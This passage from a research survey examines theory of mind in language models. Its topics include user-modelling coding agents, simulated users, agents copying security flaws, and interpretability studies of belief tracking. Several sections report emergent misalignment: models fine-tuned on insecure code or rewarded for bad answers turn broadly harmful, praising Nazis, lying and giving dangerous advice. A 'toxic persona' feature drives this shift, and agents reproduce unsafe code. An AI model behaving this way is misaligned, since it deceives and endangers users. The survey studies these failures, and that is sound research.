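In the experiment, 18 practitioners, researchers and students explained four pieces of Java code, two with the assistant and two without any AI. They took 26% less time with the assistant, 224 seconds on average instead of 304, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Their explanations were about as accurate either way. Because the control condition had no AI, even a real gain in speed could come from having any explanation of the code rather than a personalised one. Participants felt that the assistant's explanations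 suited them, and rated the fit 3.9 out of 5 on average. The experiment tests whether people like explanations that take their background into account, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model can work out that background for itself.

### Training a model to predict the user's reply

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to anticipate its user. Their assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, can ask a question, write a draft or submit its answer. After writing a draft, it predicts how the user would reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft before showing it.

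During training, a larger model plays the user and replies to every draft, including the ones the assistant discarded. For a reply of n tokens, the training penalty is

−(1/n) log p(reply | conversation, draft),

which is the ordinary next-token penalty applied to another speaker's words. A second kind of training rewards the whole conversation. The reward is the task score minus 0.01 times a measure of effort, which rises with the number and length of messages. For each request, the researchers sample several conversations and make those with above-average rewards more probable.

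Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of learning to predict by training another version with the same prompts, reward, and loop of drafting and revising, but no penalty for wrong predictions. On coding tasks, the full version passed 51.1% of the tests and the version without the penalty passed 47.0%. A simpler assistant, trained on the reward alone with no loop, passed 48.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat better when the other tasks are included, because prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons across mathematics, coding and writing. It also reduced the number of replies the user had to send on coding tasks by 8%.

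The assistant learned to predict its user. Its predictions on coding tasks scored 43.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the user's real reply, compared with 12.8 for the version without prediction training. But the user was always the same language model with the same instructions. The assistant may have learned how that model phrases its complaints, and a person's replies could be much harder to predict. It could also learn, without representing what any particular user wants, that users object when a program ignores an unusual input.

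Zeng and colleagues found that, after training, the assistant almost stopped asking questions on coding tasks. When they changed the training so that it kept asking, its scores fell in all three subjects. The coding requests left only a few behaviours to infer, so the assistant may have discovered them faster by writing a draft and seeing the user's reaction. An agent that seldom asks may therefore have judged correctly that it doesn't need to.

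### Simulated users, laboratory participants and recorded sessions

Most of these results depend on simulated users because researchers know exactly what a simulated user wants. They can therefore measure whether the agent found it out, and they can repeat the same conversation with many models. But Vijayvargiya's and Zhou's teams both acknowledge that a simulated user may be more patient, better informed and more compliant than a real one.

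Simulated users are also almost never wrong. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a second model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees it. The benchmarks reward an agent for trusting the user's answers. But if an agent asked Dana what the function returns, she would say UTC, and the agent would have to recognise that her answer is false and explain it by what she missed. The benchmarks test whether a model can find out what someone wants, but they include no false-belief test like the one about Maxi's chocolate.

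Participants in the studies by Richards and Wessel (14 people) and by Todisco's team (18 people) spent a short time on unfamiliar code that the researchers had chosen. Studies like these can show whether an explanation helped someone understand a piece of code, but not whether an assistant gets to know a programmer over several months.

Recorded sessions show what people asked for when the work was their own. In the real conversations behind the Upwork tasks, clients revealed many requirements only after the initial request, and on average 69% of these later requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. But a recording can't respond to a new agent. If the user objected because the original agent saved its changes too early, the recorded objection doesn't apply to a new agent that waits.

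Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, address this by turning a recorded session into a simulated user. Language models read the session and list what the user wanted, what would have satisfied her and what led her to raise each point. During a replay, the software tracks which points have come up and which are settled, so the simulated user objects to an early save only if the new agent makes one.

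The researchers built simulated users from 89 sessions and compared their next replies with what the real users had written. The average similarity was 53 out of 100, slightly above the 51 of an earlier simulator that works from a script of the user's recorded messages. A second test looked at how the simulated users respond to unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The careful agent should get more done with fewer corrections. With the new simulator, it did better in 66% of comparisons, while the three earlier types of simulator didn't reliably show a difference between the two agents.

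These simulated users imitate real users only roughly. In about half the replays, they asked for work that the real user had never requested. They treat silence as approval, and they can't make requests that a new agent's work might have prompted. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them.

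Kim and colleagues used the method to compare five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the user's opening request was detailed and third when it was brief, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on detailed requests and first on brief ones. The two groups had only 26 and 32 tasks, and each model tried each task once, so the rankings could easily change. If they hold up, handling what a brief request leaves out is partly a separate skill from carrying out a detailed request, and a benchmark of fully specified tasks would not measure it.

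### Does the model lack the ability or fail to use it?

If a coding agent does better with a user-modelling component, it may have lacked the ability to work out what the user wants, lacked only information about her, or had both and not used them. A lack of information wouldn't show that the agent has no theory of mind, since a human contractor who had never met the user would also need notes on her preferences.

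Experiments can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. If an instruction that contains no facts about the user improves the agent's behaviour, the agent probably had the ability already. For example, the strong prompt in the SWE-bench experiment led Claude Sonnet 4 to ask about more of the incomplete reports and fewer of the complete ones, so it didn't simply make the model ask more questions overall. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which asked more about the complete reports as well.

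Qwen 3 Coder could evidently ask questions, but it never did when it had a choice, so its failure to ask was a misleading sign of its ability. When asking was compulsory, it averaged six questions per problem and extracted more information than any other model. It made poor use of some answers, though. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it still searched the code and found them itself.

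The results in *ToM-SWE* also suggest that a coding agent may have an unused ability to model its user. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 played both the coding agent and the partner, so the same network that neglected the user while writing code could model her when that was its only job. When a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent had to do both jobs, it solved only 27% of a sample of 100 problems. Zhou and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of handling so much material at once. People can also forget their reader while concentrating on a hard problem.

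Zeng and colleagues' small model is a less clear case. Without prediction training, it remained bad at predicting the user's replies on coding tasks, even though it was prompted to do so. It may have lacked the ability, or it may just have lacked information about how this simulated user talks.

A component added to a model can also supply part of the reasoning. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) proposes a framework for theory-of-mind tasks, not specifically for code, that has an agent work out in turn what the user has observed, what she therefore believes and what she intends. A model that succeeds with such a framework can answer these questions, but the people who wrote the framework knew which questions to ask and in what order, and knowing that takes some theory of mind. A good colleague would not need prompting to consider whether Dana knew about Ravi's change.

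This may not matter to someone choosing a coding agent, since she gets the component along with the model. The behavioural claim can be true of the whole system but false of the model alone. Neither result would settle the representational claim, because a network could represent Dana's belief without using it when it writes code.

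## What models infer about the author of a piece of code

Code reveals unstated traits of its author, such as how careful or experienced she is. If language models represent the people behind a text, as Andreas argues, they may pick up these traits, which may then affect what they write. The earliest evidence about code comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced the original Codex, a model OpenAI trained on public Python code. OpenAI's current coding agent has the same name but is a different system.

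### Worse code after buggy examples

Chen and colleagues took 30 short programming problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with mistakes such as a mistyped character or a count that was off by one. They showed Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. Codex did worse on the new problem when the three solutions had bugs than when they were correct. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap was wider in larger models, although *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall.

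Codex could therefore have written better code than it did. The odd examples may have confused it, but Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such bugs. In their view, Codex was "trying" to continue the prompt rather than to help the user.

Codex may have inferred that the author was careless and written what such an author would write next. Or it may have learned that buggy code tends to follow buggy code, and continued the pattern without representing the author.

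A model that infers whether an author is careless is hard to distinguish from one that only counts bug patterns, because both can make the same prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of authors are careless and put bugs in 50% of their functions, while the rest put bugs in 10% of theirs. Before seeing any code, a reader should expect 18% of functions to have a bug. After three buggy functions by one author, Bayes' rule gives a 97% probability that she is careless, and the chance of a bug in her next function rises to 49%. A model that only counted how often an author's three buggy functions were followed by a fourth would also arrive at 49%.

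Researchers could vary the kind of bug. A model that imitates a careless author should make many kinds of mistakes, as such an author would, while a model that continues a narrow pattern should mostly repeat the kind it has seen. Researchers could also add a comment saying that a lecturer planted the bugs as an exercise, so that the code would be just as buggy but no longer suggest a careless author. The Codex experiment doesn't settle either point, because it scored only whether programs failed, not what kind of mistake they contained.

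A model may also overlook the bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish functions whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, they solved between 41.1% and 54.9% without the bug, but between 0.5% and 3.1% with it. Sometimes a model's most common completions were the same with or without the bug, so it had apparently inferred nothing from the bug.

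### What current agents copy

The effect persists in current coding agents. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects, at a place where a mistake could cause a memory error, and asked agents to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

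A second experiment came close to varying the kind of bug. Three agents each wrote a new web application in a project that already contained several finished ones. When the existing applications had security flaws that the new one could share, the proportion of correct and secure programs fell by 3.4 points on average. When they had only other kinds of flaws, the changes were small and inconsistent, even though the researchers had told the agents to follow the project's style. A sloppy author would probably make more than one kind of mistake, so this result favours the narrow pattern. It is not decisive, because even the matching flaws had a modest effect, and a weaker, general effect would be easy to miss.

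The agents' explanations are also evidence against the idea that they took the earlier author to be careless. When Sun and colleagues asked why they had written the flawed C and C++ code, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. If these explanations are accurate, the agents treated the earlier author as someone worth copying. Yet when asked to review their own code, they found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. An agent that suspected the earlier author of carelessness would have had a reason to review its code without being asked.

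As with Dana's misconception, a pure text predictor should reproduce the carelessness it infers, while an assistant should guard against it. Whether a model copies a bug is therefore not enough to show what it has inferred about the author.

### Training on insecure code

Stronger evidence that models respond to an implied character comes from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that these answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.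 According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code.

Betley's team made two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on either set did not become broadly harmful.

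The teaching control uses the same insecure code, but the assistant appears to be helping a lecturer rather than negligently or maliciously slipping security holes into a customer's program. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be enough to cause the wider change. Betley's team suggested that the teaching set is harmless because a reader can explain the assistant's replies without assuming bad intentions.

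A simpler explanation is that a model trained on the teaching set could learn to misbehave only when a request resembles the ones in that set, since the requests also differ in wording. Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-4.1. After training on the teaching set, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers surrounded the same questions with a note about preparing materials for a class. A version trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the note. If the model had learned only that the assistant means well, a mention of teaching should not have made it worse. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned, so its results still fit the original explanation.

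The wording of the prompt also matters for models trained on the original insecure code. After training on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. A standing instruction to format answers as Python text raised these figures to 25.0% and 43.3%.

### Explaining the intention away

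Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the role of intention in another way. They kept the insecure code and the requests, but began every training example with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When they removed the instruction after training, the model was much less harmful than one trained without it. They suggest that a model "perceives" malign intent in the insecure code and that, because the instruction explains this intent, training need not change the assistant's general character. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

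The same technique also works on traits that don't involve anyone's intentions. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. They think an instruction makes the matching trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. This explanation assumes only that the model predicts text, and it could also apply to the insecure code.

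They also produced emergent misalignment by training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction about an evil assistant reduced this as well. Such tastes hardly suggest malice, so the model may be responding to something broader that "malicious" describes imprecisely, perhaps a character who enjoys being contrary.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned versions of the model on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million.

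1. They asked the model the same questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 directions whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and observed whether its answers became harmful.
3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the harmful models' activations and observed whether the answers improved.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining directions most strongly, to see what each one represented.

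Ten directions passed the first three steps. The one with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts designed to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less harmful. This is causal evidence, which is much stronger than a probe alone would provide. The feature also separated every harmful model from every harmless one in the comparison. It was more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although models trained on that mix gave no harmful answers on the researchers' test.

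Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters from ordinary text before any fine-tuning. A harmful character is more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character. Its other habits then appear in answers about money, health or politics. This explanation applies Andreas's argument about authors to the character the assistant plays.

Their experiments with reinforcement learning make this more plausible. They rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers without showing them any examples to copy, and the models still became broadly harmful. One model rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought.

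The experiments show that the feature influences harmful answers, but not that it became active because the model inferred an intention from the code. The teaching control was meant to test for that inference. Researchers could test the link by checking whether the feature stays inactive after training on the teaching set. The insecure-code models were less harmful than the bad-advice models, and their features were active in an unusual combination.

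Emergent misalignment is alien in the sense that it is an unfamiliar kind of failure. But the features behind it represent concepts people already have words for, and any reader of fiction would recognise a villain or a sarcastic narrator. Wang and colleagues selected these features by their effects before working out what they represented, so ease of naming did not influence the choice.

### Disputes over the persona

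Other groups have reproduced parts of this work. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes studies that produced emergent misalignment with bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found similar directions in separately trained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and rule-breaking personas, and adding a single feature to a harmless model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also found that the form or phrasing of the training responses matters, because text on a relevant subject isn't enough to cause the effect.

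In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models acquire a general evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the original model's activations for a question were to its activations for the training examples. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and training set. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, though it varied widely between models.

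So fine-tuning on insecure code does not make a model evil in every setting. It could still produce a persona that appears more readily in some settings than in others, which is how Dubiński and colleagues describe their results. And although distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, it doesn't explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis rather than just more bad code.

Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder for the persona account to explain. In one model, the direction for misalignment after training on insecure code had almost no similarity to the direction after training on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Training on insecure code doesn't seem to give this model the same character as training on bad medical advice,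 so evidence about personas from training on advice may not apply to code.

A character is also hard to distinguish from a writing style. On one measure in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), contrasting personas scored 1.65 and contrasting writing styles 1.62, so the evidence for a persona has to come from the paper's other analyses. Response length can also mislead. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed GPT-4o's misalignment with 120 examples of secure code, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces much of a similarly quick recovery to a difference in the length of the training responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge and the questions, and that it can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

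Models seem to distinguish between a role they are playing and a text they are reading. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight pieces of harmful advice into a prompt without fine-tuning the model. When they presented the advice as demonstrations of how to answer, about a third of the scored answers to new questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% when they presented the same advice as documents. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether the advice appeared to set an example for its own replies.

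### Character and belief

Together, the results make it likely that models are sensitive to the kind of character a reply implies, and that internal features for such characters affect what the models write. It is less certain that insecure code affects them because of the intention it implies. Sensitivity to intention is part of theory of mind, and here it would go beyond following the literal request. But the character in these experiments is the one the model itself plays. In the buggy-prompt experiments, where the code has a separate author, there is much weaker evidence that models infer anything about that author.

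A programmer's character also helps to predict how she works in general, whereas a false belief helps to predict a particular mistake, which should stop once somebody corrects the belief. Dana's redundant conversion could look like carelessness, although she is a careful programmer who missed a change. An agent that blamed carelessness might search her files for other slips, such as missing checks or mistyped names. An agent that recognised her false belief would look for other places where she uses the function.

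Researchers could adapt the teaching control to test whether models infer a writer's beliefs. They would again train models on insecure code that nobody had asked for, this time using two sets with identical code and nearly identical comments. In one set, the comments would show that the assistant wrongly thinks another part of the program has already checked the user's input, so the vulnerability is an honest mistake. In the other, the comments would show that the assistant knows the input is unchecked and leaves the vulnerability anyway. If only the second set made models broadly harmful, that would be evidence that they distinguish malice from error by what the writer believes.

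## Representations of beliefs and users found inside models

Researchers can also test whether a model represents what someone believes by looking for the belief in its activations. Probes give the weakest evidence, since a model may not use the information they find. Causal interventions give stronger evidence, and the strongest comes from tracing the information step by step from the words of the prompt to the answer. Researchers have now done this for beliefs in short stories. For code, most of the evidence is about how models represent programs rather than the people who write them.

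### The state of a program

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small language model on programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The programs use five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Each training example contained five starting grids, five final grids, and a program that turned each starting grid into its final grid. The examples never showed where the robot was partway through a program. After training on 500,000 examples, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

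Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each command, to predict how far the robot was from its starting point, which way it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The combined score was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a small two-layer network. Over the second half of training, these scores rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

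If the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, a powerful probe could learn to work out the robot's position from them itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the activations and changing what the commands mean, so that "turn right", for example, now moves the robot forward. They then trained new probes to find where the robot would have gone under the new meanings. A bare list of commands would be equally useful under either set of meanings, so the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the linear probe's score fell to 53.1% and the two-layer probe's to 76.1%.

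The activations therefore seem to contain something about what the commands do. But the two-layer probe still did fairly well with meanings the model had never learned, so a good part of its original score may come from what the probe itself learned. Jin and Rinard call their test an intervention, but it didn't alter the activations, so it gives no direct evidence that the model used the robot's position to choose the next command.

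They also found hints that the model plans ahead. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two commands beyond what the model had written with a score of 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. The margin is small, and one command ahead the probe did worse than that assumption. Even a real plan would be the model's plan for its own program, not an intention it attributes to somebody else.

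### Types in real code

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) altered the activations of StarCoderBase, an open model trained on code, using real programs. They took files in which the model correctly filled in a missing type label, which states the kind of value a variable holds, such as text or a whole number. Then they renamed variables and types and deleted other labels, without changing what the program does, until the model got the label wrong. In one file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the model replace the correct type, `dict`, with a made-up one, `Repository`.

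For many such pairs, they subtracted the activations for the edited file from those for the original and averaged the differences:

t = average of [A(original) − A(edited)].

They then added this vector t to the model's activations on other edited files, all of which the model had got wrong. In Python files with renamed types, this corrected 90% of the smaller model's errors, compared with 10% for a random vector. In files with renamed variables, it corrected only 24%, compared with 17% for a random vector.

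A vector computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the errors in Python files with renamed types. In *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street, Guha calls this a strong sign that the model has a shared representation of types across the two programming languages. The representation seems only partly shared, though, because when the files contained a mixture of edits, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% of the Python errors, compared with 36% for the Python vector.

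Because the vector is an average over many types, it can't encode that a particular variable holds text. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it pushes the model back towards predicting types, a task the strange names had caused it to miss. So the experiment shows that the model's activations affect which task it carries out, but shows less about how it records each variable's type.

Guha also used this method to change which language a small coding model writes in. He averaged the model's activations for prompts that asked for Python and for prompts that asked for OCaml, a less common language, and added the difference to its activations on new prompts. The model then wrote OCaml even though these prompts didn't name a language. This comes closer to a programmer's mind, since it involves which language she wants. But the prompts used to compute the difference had named the language, so the model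 didn't have to infer what she wanted.

### What the program does and what the programmer thinks

The robot's position and a variable's type are facts about a program. A model could represent both perfectly and still, like the agent that tracked only Dana's file, not represent what the programmer believes.

An experiment that Guha describes shows how much a program can differ from what its author assumed. In early 2023, his group had 120 students with one programming course each write prompts for OpenAI's original Codex. One problem was to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. The students could see the tests that the program had to pass and revise their prompts as often as they liked. The researchers identified eight facts that a prompt for this problem needed to contain.

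One student's first prompt included seven details of the task and omitted only that the answer should have two decimal places. When the program failed, the student changed "tax" to "taxes". When it failed again, the student repeated a point already in the prompt, then gave up after one more edit. Guha concludes that students don't have a good idea of what information the model already has.

This student apparently thought the description was complete and the problem was its wording. Codex could have represented every type and intermediate value in the program it wrote without representing the student's mistake. A human tutor would probably have noticed the long decimals in the output and guessed what the student had overlooked.

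### Probing for what a character believes

Studies of beliefs have mostly used stories instead of code. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers ended the story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and others to detect whether Noor would think it was true.

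The probes for Noor's belief can't succeed by picking up a single clue. Noor thinks the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap and oat milk if she doesn't. A probe that detected only whether she saw the swap, or only which milk the statement named, would be right half the time. A linear probe that added up the two clues could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%.

The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle of the network were more than 80% accurate. This suggests that the model had already combined what happened with what Noor saw.

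Zhu and colleagues then pushed the model's activations in the directions the probes had found and had it answer questions about similar stories. The "character's belief" direction makes the statement look true from the character's point of view. The "combined" direction makes it look true to the character but false in fact. Each question had two possible answers, and the table gives the percentage the model got right. The last column counts only stories where the model was right both when the character saw the change and when she didn't.

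| Model and direction | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, combined | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, combined | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing Mistral's activations along the direction for the character's belief made almost no difference. The probe had found information about the belief in those activations, but this test gave no sign that the model used it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger representation of the facts may have outweighed the representation of the belief.

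The combined direction had a large effect, but it is less clear what it changed. DeepSeek did much better when the character was wrong and worse when she was right, so it answered hardly any more stories correctly in both cases. It may just have become more likely to choose the answer that contradicts the facts. That can't fully explain Mistral's result, because the share of stories it answered correctly in both cases nearly doubled.

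### How a model looks back for a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model works out what a character in a story believes. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because the story doesn't say that he saw her fill it.

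A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which adds to that token's activations. An operation called attention lets the model include information from earlier tokens. The model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, from the current token and another list called a key, k, from each earlier token. It weights each earlier token in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of each list, so the tokens whose keys best match the query get the most weight.

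According to Prakash and colleagues, the model uses this operation to answer the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also holds its own tag. That token now links the second character, the second container and the second drink.
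3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags reach the last token of the prompt. They match the copies stored at "coffee", and the last token takes in the tag for the second drink.
4. This tag in turn matches the one stored at "coffee", and the last token takes in the word itself.

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. It resembles a common programming pattern in which a program stores the address of a value and fetches the value only when it needs it. This suits a language model, which has to process the story before the question arrives, because the tags let it retrieve whichever fact the question requires.

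The researchers tested the last step by running the model on a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The question is again what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "tea". They copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations contained the word by that point.

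Copying the second story's activations between layers 34 and 52 into the model's run on the original story changed the answer to "beer". Carla believes the cup contains coffee in the original story and tea in the second, so "beer" is wrong for both, but it is what the lookback account predicts. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activations held the tag for the first drink, which is beer in the original story. The answer "beer" would be hard to explain if the activations already contained the name of a drink.

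The researchers also tested whether the drinks carry the tags of the characters and containers. They swapped the two sentences about filling, which reverses the tags. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" to the same words in the original run. "Beer" now carried the tags for the second character and second container, so the model answered "beer" to the question about Carla, most reliably when the change was made between layers 33 and 38.

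They also swapped the tags at the characters and containers themselves, between layers 20 and 34. This changed the answer only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. According to the account, if those activations aren't fixed, the copies at the drinks and at the question change together, so they still match.

### When one character can see another

In another version of the story, the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another tag at the added sentence to mark that one character can see the other. One copy of the tag stays at that sentence, and another goes to the question's tokens. When the two copies match, the model brings information about the character Bob can see to the question's tokens.

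To test this, the researchers compared a story in which the character can't see the other character's actions with one in which the character can. They copied activations from the second story into the first and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying the activations at the sentence about whether the character can see changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Copying those at the question changed it after layer 31.

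Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone, but making both at once did. This makes sense if the model has to match a tag at the sentence with a tag at the question, because changing only one tag breaks the match. If the information simply moved from the sentence to the question, one of the two changes should have worked alone at every layer.

It is less certain what information the model carries over to the question. The results fit the idea that it is the tag of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

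Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered about 95% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no statement about seeing and 92% when it contained one. Most of the smaller models did much worse, so they may lack the same mechanism or use it unreliably. The researchers ran their interventions only on stories the model had answered correctly, so their account explains how it succeeds but not why it fails.

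### What models record about their users

In 2024, a group at Harvard University looked for representations of the user, rather than of a character in a story, inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open chatbot. The group used linear probes and found approximate representations of the user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. It then built a dashboard that let users see and change these representations. For example, an adult who had never mentioned her age could correct the chatbot if it represented her as a child.

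*What Kind of User Are You* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the group, tested whether these representations affect the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers varied what a conversation revealed about the user and measured how the probes' readings changed. They then altered the representations directly and measured how the replies changed. They concluded that the representations affect what the chatbot writes. Because they had little data from real users, they used synthetic conversations, which may signal a person's background more clearly than real ones do.

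A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect, so a dashboard built to show age and education won't reveal that the chatbot has inferred that a user is a lawyer. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a more flexible tool. The researchers trained a second language model, called a decoder, on the first model's activations paired with questions and answers about them. The decoder can then answer new questions about the first model's activations in ordinary language.

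Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract what an assistant has inferred about its user. The researchers work at Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems. They worry, for example, that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. Their decoder did better than asking the assistant what it had inferred, and also worked in new contexts.

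A decoder raises the same doubt as the two-layer probe in the Karel experiment, since it is a language model and could work out a plausible answer from what the activations reveal about the conversation. Choi and colleagues partly answer this doubt by reporting that the decoder also predicted how the assistant would behave after targeted changes to its internals. These effects would be hard to predict by guessing from the conversation alone, because the changes leave the conversation the same.

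These chatbot studies mostly cover users' lasting traits, such as education. Traits can matter for code, since an assistant that represents Dana as an experienced developer might write her a shorter explanation. But the studies don't show whether models also represent a user's temporary, specific beliefs, such as what Dana believes about the function.

### From a mechanism to a theory of mind

The lookback experiments are the best evidence for the representational claim that internal representations of mental states drive a model's behaviour. They identify representations of who has access to which information, and changing those representations changes the model's answer as predicted.

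But no character in the restaurant stories holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so the model never has to track a false belief separately from the facts, as the test with Maxi requires. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters do hold false beliefs. The detailed account of the steps, though, comes mainly from stories about knowing and not knowing.

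The restaurant prompt also helps the model by stating that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the answer should otherwise be "unknown". Llama therefore had to apply a rule about belief that the researchers had supplied, whereas a coding agent that reads Dana's request gets no such rule.

The mechanism that uses these tags could also keep track of which customer ordered which drink, or which value a program has assigned to which variable. Prakash and colleagues think lookbacks play a basic role in many kinds of reasoning from a prompt. This is a fair reason not to call the lookback a dedicated module for theory of mind, and a sceptic could go further and say that the tags have nothing to do with minds. But people also use general abilities such as memory when they reason about others, so the mechanism's generality doesn't show that the model lacks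 theory of mind.

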